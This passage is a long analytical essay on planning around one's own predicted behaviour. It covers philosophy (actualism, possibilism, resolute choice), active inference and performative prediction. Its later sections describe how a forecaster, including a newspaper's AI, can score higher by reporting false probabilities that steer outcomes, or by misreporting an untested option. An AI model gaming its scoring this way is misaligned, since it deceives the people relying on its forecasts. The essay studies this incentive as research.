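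*Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) describes a market that partly replaces this forecast with a price. The winner at each step pays the previous winner for the right to act, collects the reward for its own step, and then sells the right to the next winner. Suppose several bidders at the ridge know that turning back earns 10 points. Competition pushes the price there towards 10, so a bidder at base camp can afford to pay nearly 10 for the right to go north. That bidder needs to predict the price at the ridge, but not what the buyer will do there.

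According to Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, each bidder at equilibrium has an incentive to offer the full long-run value of its position. Before the market reaches equilibrium, prices can be misleading. For example, if a buyer at the ridge pays 10 points and then continues, the robot is stranded and the buyer loses those points, but the bidder that sent the robot north still profits.

*Economy of Minds* (2026) gives a limit on how much a multi-step auction can lose through inaccurate bids. If every bid is within β of the best long-run value that the agents can achieve after that bidder acts, the winner is at most 2β worse than the best bidder at that step. Over H steps with discount factor γ, the total loss is at most

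2β(1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^(H−1)).

With β = 0.05, γ = 0.9 and ten steps, this is about 0.65. The bids must be this accurate after every history the agents can reach, including rare ones such as the survey robot's arrival at the ridge.

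## Whether to plan around one's own predicted failures

An agent planning several steps ahead may have good evidence that it will do the wrong thing at a later step. Philosophers usually discuss this through the case of Professor Procrastinate. A journal asks him to review a book, and he is the best person for the job. But he puts things off, and if he accepts but never writes the review, the journal gets none. If he declines, someone else will write an adequate one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) traces the case to Holly Smith, who in 1978 described a professor asked to comment on a student's paper. The book review version comes from Jackson and Pargetter's *Oughts, options, and actualism* (1986).

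Suppose accepting and writing the review is worth 10, accepting and not writing it is worth 0, and declining is worth 5. Going by his record, the professor has a 0.3 chance of writing the review if he accepts. Accepting then has an expected value of 0.3 × 10 = 3, which is less than the 5 he gets from declining. Accepting would be the better choice only if his chance of writing the review were above 0.5.

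The survey robot at base camp has the same kind of problem, with a break-even chance of 0.6. Levi objects to assigning credences to the acts one is choosing between now. His objection does not apply to the professor's forecast, because the forecast is about a later choice.

### What he would do and what he could do

Actualists hold that what someone ought to do now depends on what they would actually do afterwards. If the professor would not write the review after accepting, accepting leads to an outcome with a value of 0 and declining leads to one with a value of 5, so on this view he ought to decline. Most of the debate assumes there is a definite fact about what the person would do.

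The actualists' case is most persuasive when the stakes are high. In one variant, a student whose paper goes unread gets no job offers and commits suicide. It is hard to believe that the professor ought to agree to read the paper if he would not then read it. In Christopher Woodard's example about self-interest, a woman who is afraid of flying can buy a plane ticket but would not board the plane. Buying the ticket would waste her money, even though nothing would prevent her from boarding.

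Possibilists hold that someone ought to do whatever belongs to the best series of acts they *can* perform over their life. The professor can accept and then write, so on this view he ought to accept. Possibilists mainly object that actualism lets people escape obligations by having a bad character. Suppose a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow if he kills nobody today, but will kill nobody tomorrow if he kills one person today. Actualism implies that he ought to kill someone today, even though he could easily kill nobody on either day.

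Possibilists can still explain why a friend should tell the professor to decline. The friend cannot make him write, so the best the friend can do is get him to say no. Fred Feldman compares this to a case where lives depend on a child turning right, but the child always does the opposite of what he is told. We should not tell him to turn right. Many possibilists add that the professor has a conditional obligation to decline, given that he would not write. The two sides can therefore agree about what the friend should say, but they still disagree about what the professor should conclude, because he, unlike the friend, controls whether he would write.

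Jackson and Pargetter, who are actualists, hold that Professor Procrastinate ought to decline the review because he would not write it if he accepted. But they also hold that he ought to accept and write it. He cannot do both, yet they insist that an ethical theory must leave it possible for someone to do everything they ought. They answer that if he did accept and write the review, the prediction that he would not write it would be false. It would then also be false that he ought to decline, so he would have violated no obligation.

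The blog post *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) points out that this answer fails when the professor has only a probability to go on. If he accepts and, against the odds, writes the review, it remains true that he was unlikely to write it when he accepted, so he ought to have declined even though things turned out well. This objection matters for planning because a planner has only forecasts of what it would do. The post also argues that an agent can have reasons only for separate acts, not for a sequence of them. That is less convincing when a single decision controls several steps, as when the robot locks its steering at base camp.

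Some philosophers think that a free choice requires an open future, in which there is no fact yet about what the professor would do. *Probabilism* develops an alternative to actualism and possibilism that is compatible with this view.

### What he can secure now

On intermediate views, which philosophers call securitism, the relevant futures are those the agent can bring about by what he decides now. Smith moved to a view of this kind in 1978, and Douglas Portmore later developed another. On Portmore's view, the agent can secure a course of action if he could now have intentions and reasonable attitudes that would lead him to carry it out.

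The forecast of 0.3 could arise in two different situations. In one, the professor is inclined to accept out of politeness, without meaning to write the review. If he decided today to write it and set aside three days for it, his chance of finishing would be 0.9. Accepting with that intention is worth 9, so a securitist would tell him to form the intention and accept. An actualist who asks only what would happen if he accepted would tell him to decline, because he would accept insincerely. In the other situation, nothing he can decide today would raise the chance above 0.3. A securitist would then treat the professor's later failure much like another person's and tell him to decline.

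Possibilists object that securitists, too, sometimes recommend terrible acts. In an example adapted from Jacob Ross, Sally is a good person, but kidnappers will corrupt her character. Whatever she intends now, she will kill someone in five years, and the best she can secure is that she kills one person instead of two. When the time comes, though, she will be able to refrain from killing anyone. Portmore's view implies that, as of now, she ought to kill one person in five years, but that once the five years are up, she ought to kill nobody. Ross revised the theory so that at both times she ought to kill nobody.

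Ross's change seems right as a judgement about what Sally ought to do, but she still needs to predict what she will do. If she can arrange today for someone to restrain her in five years, she has reason to do so because of what she would do otherwise, not because killing one person would be acceptable.

### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

Economists have studied the same problem as one of changing preferences. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked whether a person who is free to reconsider a plan will stick to it, even if everything turns out as expected. His example is someone who spreads a fixed stock of consumption over a period from 0 to T. At time τ the person values a plan at

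∫ λ(*t* − τ) *u*(C(*t*), *t*) d*t*, taken from 0 to T,

where C(*t*) is consumption at time *t*, *u* is the satisfaction it gives, and λ is the weight the person puts on satisfaction at that distance from the present. Strotz showed that the person will keep confirming the original plan only if λ(*t*) = *kᵗ* for some constant *k*, which means that each extra day of delay reduces the weight by the same proportion.

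The professor's own motives could violate this condition. Suppose that writing the review gives him 6 units of discomfort from the effort on the day and 10 units of satisfaction the day after. These units measure his feelings, not the overall values of 10, 5 and 0. He gives full weight to today and half weight to every later day.

1. A week ahead, writing is worth ½ × 10 − ½ × 6 = 2 to him, so he plans to write.
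2. On the day, it is worth ½ × 10 − 6 = −1, so he does something else.

If he instead reduced the weight by 10 percent for each day of delay, writing would be worth 0.9 × 10 − 6 = 3 on the day. A week earlier it would be worth 3 × 0.9⁷, or about 1.4, so he would choose to write both times. The forecast of 0.3 also fits the original weighting. If the effort is only 4 on three days out of ten, writing is worth 1 to him on those days, and he does it.

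According to Strotz, someone who foresees such a change of mind can precommit by removing the later option or arranging a penalty. If the professor had to pay a fine worth 2 on any day he was due to write and did not, he would write, because writing would be worth −1 to him and not writing −2. Otherwise, he can choose a plan that takes his later change of mind into account.

In the 1970s, Peter Hammond contrasted naive choice, which ignores a coming change in tastes, with sophisticated choice, which allows for it. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* describes how to calculate each for a consumer whose tastes are U⁽¹⁾ in the first period and U⁽²⁾ in the second. The naive consumer uses U⁽¹⁾ to decide how much to consume now, and later uses U⁽²⁾ to divide up what is left. The sophisticated consumer first works out how she would use U⁽²⁾ to divide what remained after each possible first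 choice, and then uses U⁽¹⁾ to choose among the results. In his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, Edward McClennen defended resolute choice, in which a person adopts a plan and later carries it out because they adopted it.

| Chooser | Reasoning when the journal asks | Decision | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | The best plan is to accept and write, worth 10 | Accepts | 3 |
| Sophisticated | Accepting is worth 3 and declining is worth 5 | Declines | 5 |
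| Resolute | Having adopted the plan, I will write | Accepts | 10, if this is true |

The resolute professor does best only if adopting the plan changes what he later does. Let *r* be his chance of writing once he has adopted it. Accepting is worth 10*r*, which is more than 5 only if *r* is above 0.5. If *r* is still 0.3, he gets 3 on average, the same as the naive professor. His record may consist of reviews he firmly resolved to write, in which case the 0.3 already includes the effect of resolving.

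If adopting the plan does raise *r* to, say, 0.8, a sophisticated professor who knows this will also adopt the plan and accept. A planner like Self-AIXI, which values an action by predicting its own later actions, could do the same if its self-model accounted for the effect of adopting a plan. So resolute choice does not give anyone a reason to ignore a forecast. McClennen's distinctive claim is that when the time comes to write and the professor would rather do something else, it can still be rational for him to write because he planned to.

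A forecast can also depend on what the agent is inclined to do now. In an example from the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, a procrastinator can make a phone call now or play a computer game and leave the call to his future self. When he is about to call, he expects his future self to be just as willing, so he might as well play. But once he goes back to the game, he has no reason to expect his future self to call, and it seems better to call now. Schwarz says that this instability arises only in causal decision theory. An evidential decision theorist would not keep switching, because he would judge each option by the forecast that holds if he chooses it. The professor's 0.3 is a conditional forecast of this kind, since it is his chance of writing *given* that he accepts.

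### How an intention can change the forecast

Michael Bratman's work on intention suggests how adopting a plan could raise *r*. On his account, an intention settles a question so that the agent can base plans on the answer. If the professor intends to write the review in the second week of May, he stops considering invitations for that week and starts thinking about which books he will need. He also does not reconsider every time he feels like doing something else.

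This resistance to reconsidering can greatly increase the chance that a plan is carried out. If the professor reconsiders the review on each of 11 mornings, with a 10 percent chance of dropping it each time, his chance of writing it is 0.9¹¹, or about 0.31. If he reconsiders only twice, with the same 10 percent chance each time, his chance of writing it is 0.81, and accepting is worth 8.1.

However, an agent can base plans on an intention only if he can assume that he will carry it out. In *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, White grants for the sake of argument that it is irrational to fully intend something one justifiably believes one is unlikely to do. If the professor knows that he keeps even his firmest resolutions only 30 percent of the time, he cannot count on finishing the review just because he tells himself that the matter is settled. He could still try to write it, but he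 should not book a talk that depends on it. To form an intention he can rely on, he may first have to change something else, such as how often he reconsiders or what he would lose by giving up.

### White's case for using predictions, and his limit on it

White argues that people have a responsibility to manage their own flaws, and that this requires predicting their own free choices. He imagines someone who ought to call his mother on Mother's Day and speak kindly to her, but usually ends up saying something cruel. This person should probably send an email instead.

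Berislav Marušić objects that people who predict their own free conduct treat something that is up to them as if it were not. White replies that the caller admits only that he cannot settle *now* how he will speak later, and can still accept that he will be responsible for what he says. This seems right, since someone who avoids the call because he expects to be cruel is not denying that the cruelty would be his own.

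Predicting that one will probably fail to do the right thing doesn't remove the reasons for doing it, either. White describes a criminal outside a police station who will probably walk in and then leave without confessing. Confessing may matter so much that he should go in anyway. Similarly, if a finished review were worth 20 instead of 10, accepting would be worth 6, and the professor should accept even though he has only a 0.3 chance of writing it.

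However, White does not think that only expected value matters. In one example, Pierre is bad at keeping secrets, and a friend has just told him one. He expects to reveal it eventually, so he reveals it now, while it will impress a popular crowd. If he will betray his friend either way, telling the secret now has the higher expected value, but he seems to be using his weakness as an excuse.

White proposes that a person who predicts failing at the best course of action may choose a second-best course over the failed attempt only if the reasons for doing so are not also reasons to prefer it to the best course. Sparing the mother's feelings passes this test, because a kind phone call would also spare them. Impressing the crowd fails it, because Pierre could not do that if he kept the secret. But he may reveal the secret now if he would otherwise reveal it later, when it would do his friend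 much more harm.

Suppose that declining would free the professor for a holiday, which he would have to give up if he accepted, even if he never wrote the review. If the holiday accounts for 3 of the 5 points for declining, the rule excludes those points, because the holiday is also a reason to prefer declining to writing the review. Declining then has 2 points and accepting has 3, so he should accept. If the holiday accounts for only 1 point, declining still has 4, and he may decline.

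This result is plausible because the journal gains on average when the professor accepts, while the burden falls on him. The rule is harder to defend in another of White's examples, where a man on a strict diet eats a pizza because he expects to give up the diet soon anyway. If he is right, refusing the pizza deprives him of a pleasure and does almost nothing for his health or for anyone else. One could object that each such excuse makes failure more likely, but that is a consequence an expected-value calculation can include.

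White raises a similar doubt about a woman who is quitting smoking but keeps a nearly full pack to avoid wasting $10 if she relapses. Keeping the pack makes a relapse more likely, so expected value may be enough to explain her mistake. He leans towards a further rule against weakening one's own resolve but is unsure whether it is needed.

### A choice to forecast or a choice to settle

These disputes rest on a disagreement about whether the professor's later choice is a fact for him to forecast or still his own to settle. In the draft paper *Prediction and Decision*, Hieronymi (2026) argues that it can be both. People can be certain of a choice they have not yet made, as when a woman trusts a friend's prediction that she will decide to adopt a child. A whistle-blower may decide to come forward partly because she is sure that her resolve will hold. Hieronymi thinks the trouble in the professor's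 case is that he predicts he will do one thing and believes he should do another. The trouble cannot be that he forecasts his own choice if such forecasts are harmless when they are welcome.

Hieronymi also distinguishes being certain of an outcome from being unable to affect it. Someone with a genetic condition may have a 30 percent chance of developing an illness whatever they decide, so they can only plan around it. The professor's 70 percent chance of failing may rest on equally good evidence, but it depends on what he decides. He should first look for a way to make himself write, such as a fine. If he finds none, she thinks he should decline, because simply resolving more firmly to write would be irresponsible when others may suffer.

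Planning, then, depends more on whether the professor can do anything now to settle his later choice than on whether that choice will be his own, which nearly everyone accepts. Whether he can is partly an empirical question, and the most useful evidence would be a record of what he did after accepting reviews, sorted by whether he had made a firm resolution, set a deadline or arranged a penalty. He could toss a coin to decide which reviews get a penalty, so that he doesn't save penalties for reviews he was going to write anyway.

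A short record is weak evidence of how likely he is to write a review he accepts. If his true chance were 0.5, he would still write three or fewer out of ten about 17 percent of the time, but he would write thirty or fewer out of a hundred less than once in 10,000 times. And if he always declines, he never finds out whether he has improved, just as the robot that always goes south never sees itself turn back at the ridge. He could accept a few short reviews that others could easily replace, although finishing those may not show that he would finish a long one.

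Other parts of the dispute are normative, and the professor's record of follow-through could not settle them. They include whether he may count the holiday in favour of declining, and whether having adopted a plan gives him a reason to carry it out. An actualist and a possibilist could accept every figure in his record, and accept that nothing he can do today would change the 0.3, but still disagree about whether he does wrong when he declines.

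## Whether match to a modelled future is an objective test of a plan

If Professor Procrastinate plans to write the review, predicts that he won't, and never does, then his prediction was correct but his plan failed. Someone who checked his plan against a model of the future could report either result. An outsider judging the survey robot's northern plan has the same difficulty, because they could compare it with what the robot expects to do, what it does, or what its owners want.

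### Execution, accuracy and value

These comparisons answer different questions:

1. Comparing the plan with the agent's forecast of its own actions shows how likely the agent thinks it is to carry the plan out.
2. Comparing the forecast with what happens shows how accurate the forecast was.
3. Comparing the forecast outcome with the goal shows how much the agent can expect to gain.

Suppose the robot plans to go north and turn back at the ridge, and estimates a 0.8 chance that it will turn back and so carry out the plan. Checking that estimate requires a record of many trips, because an accurate estimate means the robot will turn back on about 80 out of 100. The plan is worth 8 points on average, compared with 6 for the southern route. If the robot instead plans to stay at base camp all day, it can be certain that it will, and be right. That plan does perfectly on execution and accuracy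 but earns no points.

Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, drew similar distinctions for weather forecasts. Consistency is the match between a forecast and the forecaster's own judgement, quality is the match between forecasts and observations, and value is the benefit to people who use the forecasts to make decisions. Quality and value correspond closely to accuracy and value here, but consistency is about honest reporting rather than carrying out a plan. Murphy also noted that a forecast's value does not always rise with its quality.

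For example, the robot's two routes are worth the same when its chance of turning back is 0.6. Suppose the true chance is 0.62, so the northern route is worth 6.2 points and the southern route 6. The robot would go south if its self-model predicted 0.58 and north if its self-model predicted 0.9, even though 0.58 is much closer to the truth.

Accuracy is an even worse guide when an agent uses it to choose between plans. Suppose one plan has a 95 percent chance of earning 1 point and another has a 50 percent chance of earning 10. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, the error of a forecast can be measured as the squared difference between the forecast and the result. An agent that forecasts the true probability of success, *p*, then has an expected error of *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.0475 for the first plan and 0.25 for the second. An agent that chose the plan it could forecast more accurately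 would choose the first, although that plan earns 0.95 points on average and the second earns 5.

### Plans as predictions

John Wentworth's *Plans Are Predictions, Not Optimization Targets* gives another reason to treat plans as predictions, unrelated to making them come true. It starts with a high-school student who wants to be a doctor. She follows the standard plan of college, medical school and residency, and tries to make each step happen. Wentworth thinks this will probably go well because other people have already worked out the steps.

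Someone who wanted to build a solid-state amplifier in 1940 had no such list. Nobody had built one, the first concrete attempts had failed, and about the safest prediction was that there would be surprises. Wentworth thinks this person should make several plans and treat the main one as a modal expectation, meaning the path that seems most likely given their own efforts. He thinks they should aim at robust bottlenecks, problems they would have to solve under many different plans. For the amplifier, he would have made sure that he could build prototypes quickly, even from strange materials, and looked for ways to see the fields and charges inside them.

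Suppose the inventor has five approaches. The most promising has a 0.3 chance of being the one that works, the others have a 0.1 chance each, and there is a 0.3 chance that the answer is something nobody has thought of. A tool required only by the most promising approach will be useful with probability 0.3, while one that three of the others also require will be useful with probability 0.6 and seems more likely to help with the unknown approach too.

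A modal path can also be unlikely. If a plan has ten steps, and each independently has a 0.9 chance of going as expected, the chance that they all do is only about 0.35. This is still the most likely single path, because a path with one particular surprise has a chance of about 0.04. If events depart from a plan like this, that is only weak evidence that the planner did a bad job.

Wentworth gives his own research as an example. He had planned to give AI systems human values as their goal, but later thought that corrigibility, roughly a willingness to accept correction, was probably a better aim. He had chosen his problems to be useful under many plans, so he kept most of his research agenda.

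Some readers objected to Wentworth's terminology. One replied that a bottleneck is also something to aim at and that the amplifier is still the final goal, so his advice is to start with subgoals that help on many paths. The same reader pointed out that a plan includes the actions the planner chooses as well as the events the planner predicts. Another said that a target can be a few landmarks with room for variation between them, so a person can aim at a plan without knowing every step.

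These objections seem right about the wording, but they don't affect the practical advice. Wentworth doesn't judge his own planning by whether events matched the plan, either. He wants a target that still looks good in hindsight, even after the plan has failed. By that standard, planning can be good even if the forecast was badly wrong.

### Whether predicting and planning are the same work

In the AXRP podcast interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024), Kulveit explains the background to active inference, a theory from neuroscience. On this view, the brain constantly predicts its sensory inputs and passes on only the difference between the prediction and the input. Active inference adds that the brain uses the same machinery to act. For example, it predicts that the arm will rise, and the arm moves until the prediction is true.

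Yudkowsky, in *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity*, accepts that something like this happens in people but denies that it reveals a general law. He says he can sometimes get out of bed by putting an image of himself getting up into the part of his mind that holds his plans for movement. The image feels like a prediction, but he treats it as a plan he is changing, because it serves to control his body. He does not raise his estimate of how likely he is to get up. In his view, the human brain happens to reuse some predictive machinery for control, and other minds need not. The chess computer Deep Blue kept prediction and planning separate and played very well.

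Deep Blue shows that a planner can succeed while keeping them separate. But when it evaluated its later moves, it assumed it would choose the best one it could find, so it never had to allow for its own lapses. Professor Procrastinate has to allow for his, so he needs a forecast of his own behaviour to choose well.

One reader of Yudkowsky's essay replied that large planning problems mix prediction and decision even without lapses. A writer deciding whether to aim a blog post at readers like Alice or readers like Bob needs to predict whether the post will include a certain idea. When the writer turns to the idea itself, whether to include it becomes a decision, and the writer needs to predict who the readers will be. Yudkowsky's reader suggested that a good method for planning something too large to consider all at once might involve frequent switching like this, and that non-human minds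 could develop it too.

That may be right, but a writer who switches back and forth can end up with a poor plan that matches every forecast. Suppose a post for Alice is worth 10 with the idea and 2 without it, and a post for Bob is worth 4 with it and 6 without.

1. The writer predicts a 0.3 chance of including the idea. Writing for Alice is then worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4, and writing for Bob is worth 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 6 = 5.4, so the writer chooses Bob.
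2. For Bob, the post is better without the idea, so the writer leaves it out.
3. The post is worth 6. Leaving out the idea was what the writer had thought most likely, and each decision was the best response to the other.

If the writer had made both decisions together, the post would have been worth 10. So even where planning depends on self-prediction, matching the prediction does not show that a plan is good.

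Predicting an outcome and investing in it also depend on different reasons. *Believing In*, an essay about what people mean when they say they believe in a project, points out that whether snow would be welcome has no bearing on the probability of snow tomorrow, but someone deciding whether to invest in a bakery should be more willing if the bakery would be a good thing. The essay adds that people can do both at once, investing heavily in a project while estimating its chance of success.

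### Expected free energy

Active inference has a precise formula for scoring plans. For a plan π, *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) splits the score, called expected free energy, into two parts:

G(π) ≈ D[Q(*o* | π) ‖ P(*o*)] + E[H(*o* | *s*)].

Lower scores are better. Q(*o* | π) is the probability the agent gives to outcome *o* if it follows the plan, and P(*o*) is the probability it would *prefer* that outcome to have. The first part, risk, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of Q from P, Σ Q ln(Q/P), which is zero when the two distributions are the same. The second part, ambiguity, is the average uncertainty about what the agent will observe when the underlying state *s* is known. With natural logarithms, both are measured in nats.

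Active inference uses a different quantity, variational free energy, to fit the agent's beliefs to its observations. The formulas look alike, but *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) stresses that they are fundamentally different kinds of function. Variational free energy depends on a distribution of beliefs over states, whereas expected free energy depends on a plan, so making a model accurate and choosing a plan are separate calculations. The two are connected through the agent's self-prediction, because in this theory the plan with the lowest expected free energy is the most likely one.

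#### A certain success that scores worse

To see how risk differs from ordinary value, suppose the only outcomes are success and failure, the preferred probability of success is 0.9, and ambiguity is zero. One plan succeeds with probability 0.9 and another always succeeds.

The first plan's predictions match the preferences exactly, so its risk is 0. The second plan's risk is 1 × ln(1/0.9), or about 0.105 nats. Since lower risk is better, the agent should choose the first plan, which fails one time in ten.

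Expected utility gives the opposite ranking if each outcome's utility is the logarithm of its preferred probability. Success then has utility ln 0.9 ≈ −0.105, and failure has utility ln 0.1 ≈ −2.303.

| Predicted success | Risk (lower is better) | Expected utility (higher is better) | Entropy of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | −0.325 | 0.325 |
| 1 | 0.105 | −0.105 | 0 |

The difference comes from entropy, a measure of how uncertain an outcome is, which is in the last column. Risk is the negative of the sum of expected utility and entropy. The plan that sometimes fails loses 0.22 in expected utility but gains 0.325 in entropy.

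Match to a modelled future is the right test for some goals. If a robot's owners want nine tenths of its photographs to show the northern valley and one tenth the southern, a plan that always photographs the northern valley is worse than one that matches those proportions. But people who say they want success usually don't also want a fixed proportion of failures.

A designer can reduce the problem by making the preferences sharper. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020) gives the preferred distribution a parameter β that controls how strongly it favours high-reward states. In the example, doubling β squares the preferred odds of success, from 9:1 to 81:1, which raises the preferred probability to about 0.988. Certain success now scores 0.012, which is better than the 0.127 for the plan with a 0.9 chance, but a plan with a 0.988 chance would still beat both.

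With a preferred probability of 1, a plan certain to succeed scores 0 and any plan that might fail scores infinity, so a 0.999 chance of success scores the same as a 0.1 chance.

#### Ambiguity and contingent plans

Suppose two plans have equal risk, but one takes the robot through fog on 30 percent of trips, and in fog its camera reading is as unpredictable as a coin toss. The uncertainty in fog is ln 2 ≈ 0.693 nats, so that plan's ambiguity is 0.3 × 0.693 ≈ 0.208, and it scores worse. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) interprets this part of the score as a preference for states whose observations are well predicted. Avoiding fog may be wise if the robot needs to see where it is going, but even if it doesn't, the formula penalises the plan because its observations are hard to forecast.

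The standard score also covers only fixed action sequences. Suppose one path from the ridge is passable only in clear weather and another only in fog, and each kind of weather is equally likely. A fixed sequence has to name one path, so it succeeds half the time. If the preferred probability of success is 0.9, its risk is 0.511. A contingent plan, in which the agent checks the weather before choosing a path, always succeeds and has a risk of 0.105. A planner that scored only fixed sequences would never consider this better plan. *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026) notes that the standard score does not represent later actions that depend on what the agent observes, so a planner needs another way to account for them.

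Expected free energy compares a plan's predicted outcomes with preferences that someone has to supply, so it is not a neutral comparison of the plan with the future. The preference for 0.9 over certainty also comes from the choice of formula, and nothing in the world can show that this preference is correct.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A plan's forecast may change the events used to check its accuracy, especially if the agent reads it. That would make accuracy a less objective test than it seems.

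A scoring rule assigns a number to a forecast based on what happens. A rule is strictly proper if a forecaster whose report has no influence on events gets the highest expected score only by reporting its true beliefs. One example is the quadratic rule. For two outcomes with forecast probabilities *p* and 1 − *p*, the score is twice the probability given to the outcome that happened, minus *p*² + (1 − *p*)². If the robot's chance of turning back is fixed at 0.6, a report of 0.6 scores 0.52 on average and a report of 0.8 scores 0.44.

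Now suppose that the robot's steering program reads the report, and that the robot's chance of turning back becomes 0.36 + 0.4*p*. The only report that is true after the robot reacts is *p* = 0.6, since 0.36 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.6. Its expected score is still 0.52. But the forecaster gets its highest expected score, 0.536, by exaggerating and reporting 0.8, which raises the chance to 0.68. The false report loses some points for inaccuracy, but it gains more by moving the chance further from one half, where events are hardest to predict.

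Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) proved in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that this problem affects every strictly proper rule. For any such rule and any fixed point strictly between 0 and 1, the world can react to forecasts in a way that makes the fixed point the only true forecast but gives some other report a higher score. They also showed that when the reaction is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the highest-scoring report is almost never a fixed point, leaving aside forecasts that give some outcome a probability of 0. In simulations with the quadratic rule and five outcomes, the straight-line distance between the highest-scoring report and the resulting probabilities averaged 0.10.

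Even an accurate forecast may be a bad one to publish. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI predicts whether there will be a run on a bank, and readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 percent are all fixed points, meaning that each would come true if published. The quadratic rule gives 0.82 for both 10 and 90 percent and 0.52 for 60 percent, so a fairly safe bank gets the same score as one that will probably collapse. In a discussion of *Proper scoring rules don’t guarantee predicting fixed points*, a commenter noted that a forecast of tomorrow's sunrise comes true without being a self-fulfilling prophecy, because the sun would rise anyway. The reply suggested using "self-fulfilling prophecy" only for cases with at least two possible fixed points, such as the bank.

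#### Better rules and their limits

Better scoring rules exist for yes-or-no forecasts. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) constructs a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate events in its model. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that a designer who knows a limit on the forecast's influence can make the error in the best report as small as desired. But their rule then weights accuracy very unevenly across probabilities. With an influence of 0.4 and an error limit of 0.01, accuracy near a probability of 2/3 counts about 110 times as much as accuracy near 1/2. For forecasts with more than two outcomes, they proved that no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

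They also describe methods that do not reward the forecaster for its influence. One is to treat the latest chance as fixed, choose the best report for it, let the world react, and repeat. If the robot's forecaster starts at 0.8, the chance becomes 0.68. It then reports 0.68, and the chance becomes 0.632, then 0.613, approaching 0.6. In the bank example, the result depends on the starting point. A first forecast of 50 percent leads down to 10 percent, and a first forecast of 70 percent leads up to 90 percent. The procedure finds a true forecast in both cases, without regard to which outcome is better.

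#### Forecasts for each possible action

Another approach is to forecast what would happen after each action. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, show that publishing a forecast does not change the probabilities it describes if the forecast conditions on information that separates it from the outcome. For example, the robot's forecast may affect which route the robot takes. If the forecast does not affect what happens once the robot has taken that route, a separate forecast for each route has a definite correct answer.

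Ordinary scoring rules can still reward a false forecast. Suppose a quadratic rule scores the forecaster only on the route the robot takes. The southern route always earns the robot 6 points, so a forecast for it is certain to be right and scores 1. On the northern route, the robot would turn back with probability 0.7, and an honest forecast scores 0.58 on average. If the forecaster falsely reports 0.5, the robot calculates that the northern route is worth 5 points and goes south. The forecaster then scores 1, and the robot earns 6 points when it could have expected 7. Because the robot never takes the northern route, nobody tests the false report.

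Boeken and colleagues call a forecast observationally correct if it is right about actions the agent sometimes takes, and counterfactually correct if it is right about actions the agent never takes. They prove that a strictly proper scoring rule picks out observationally correct forecasts when the forecast influences nothing. The rule can't pick out counterfactually correct ones, because actions the agent never takes produce no results to score. Yiling Chen and colleagues proposed in 2014 having decision makers choose partly at random, which would occasionally test every conditional forecast. The robot would then sometimes have to take a route it believes is worse.

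### Four meanings of "objective"

Suppose the robot makes only one trip. It expects to turn back at the ridge with probability 0.7, so it goes north for an expected 7 points. At the ridge it presses on and earns nothing. Whether its plan was objectively good depends on what "objectively" means.

"Objective" might mean that different evaluators get the same answer. Two engineers with the same model, the same points and the same rule for combining them will both calculate that the plan was worth 7 points. They can do this before the trip, and the trip's result doesn't affect the calculation. Their agreement guards against arithmetic mistakes and personal bias, but both will be wrong if the model is wrong. If one uses expected free energy and the other uses expected utility, they can share every prediction and preference and still disagree about whether certain success is better than a 0.9 chance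 of it.

A match can also have a second meaning, that the model is true. One trip is weak evidence for or against a probability. The robot had a 0.3 chance of pressing on if its true chance of turning back was 0.7, and a 0.6 chance if its true chance of turning back was 0.4. Because the robot pressed on, the trip doubles the odds of 0.4 relative to 0.7. The trip would refute the model only if the model had ruled out what happened.

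A long trip can provide more evidence than its final result. If the robot also predicted how much charge it would use on each of 40 stretches of the route, an engineer can check all 40 predictions, although one fault might affect many of them. These checks cover only the route the robot took. A model can be wrong about actions an agent never tries even if it is right about everything the agent experiences. This happened with the two copies, whose mutual defection was a subjective but not an objective embedded equilibrium.

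"Objective" can also refer to the actual result. The robot earned 0 points, and anyone can confirm this without a model once they agree how to count points. But a single result depends on luck as well as the plan's quality. If the chance of turning back really was 0.7, the northern plan earns nothing on 30 percent of trips but averages 1 point more than the southern plan. An owner who dropped any plan that failed on its first trip would have a 30 percent chance of dropping the better one. Over 100 trips, the average would usually fall within 1 point of 7. The auction that tests whether recommendations deliver the predicted rewards needs many rounds for the same reason.

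Finally, an evaluator could measure the plan's regret against the best of a stated set of alternatives. If the only alternative is the southern route, the regret is 6. If the set also includes going north with the steering locked so that the robot must turn back, the regret is 10. The size of a mistake is therefore undefined until the alternatives are listed.

After one trip, the evaluator has seen only one of the results needed to calculate regret and must get the others elsewhere. This is easy for the southern route, which always scores 6 points. It is also fairly easy for someone who bought a few shares in one company, because market prices show what a few shares in another would have earned, and so small a purchase would hardly have changed those prices. The result of an untried path over the ridge has to come from a model, so the measure is only as reliable as that model.

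If the world reacts to the agent's choice, the evaluator also has to decide whether a different choice would have changed that reaction. In the earlier example, the forecaster's report affects the robot's steering, and after a report of 0.8 the robot's chance of turning back is 0.68. If that chance would have been the same under any report, the best report was 0.68, and 0.8 has an expected regret of about 0.029. If the chance would have changed with the report, 0.8 was the best choice and has no regret. The true forecast of 0.6 has no regret on the first assumption and a regret of 0.016 on the second.

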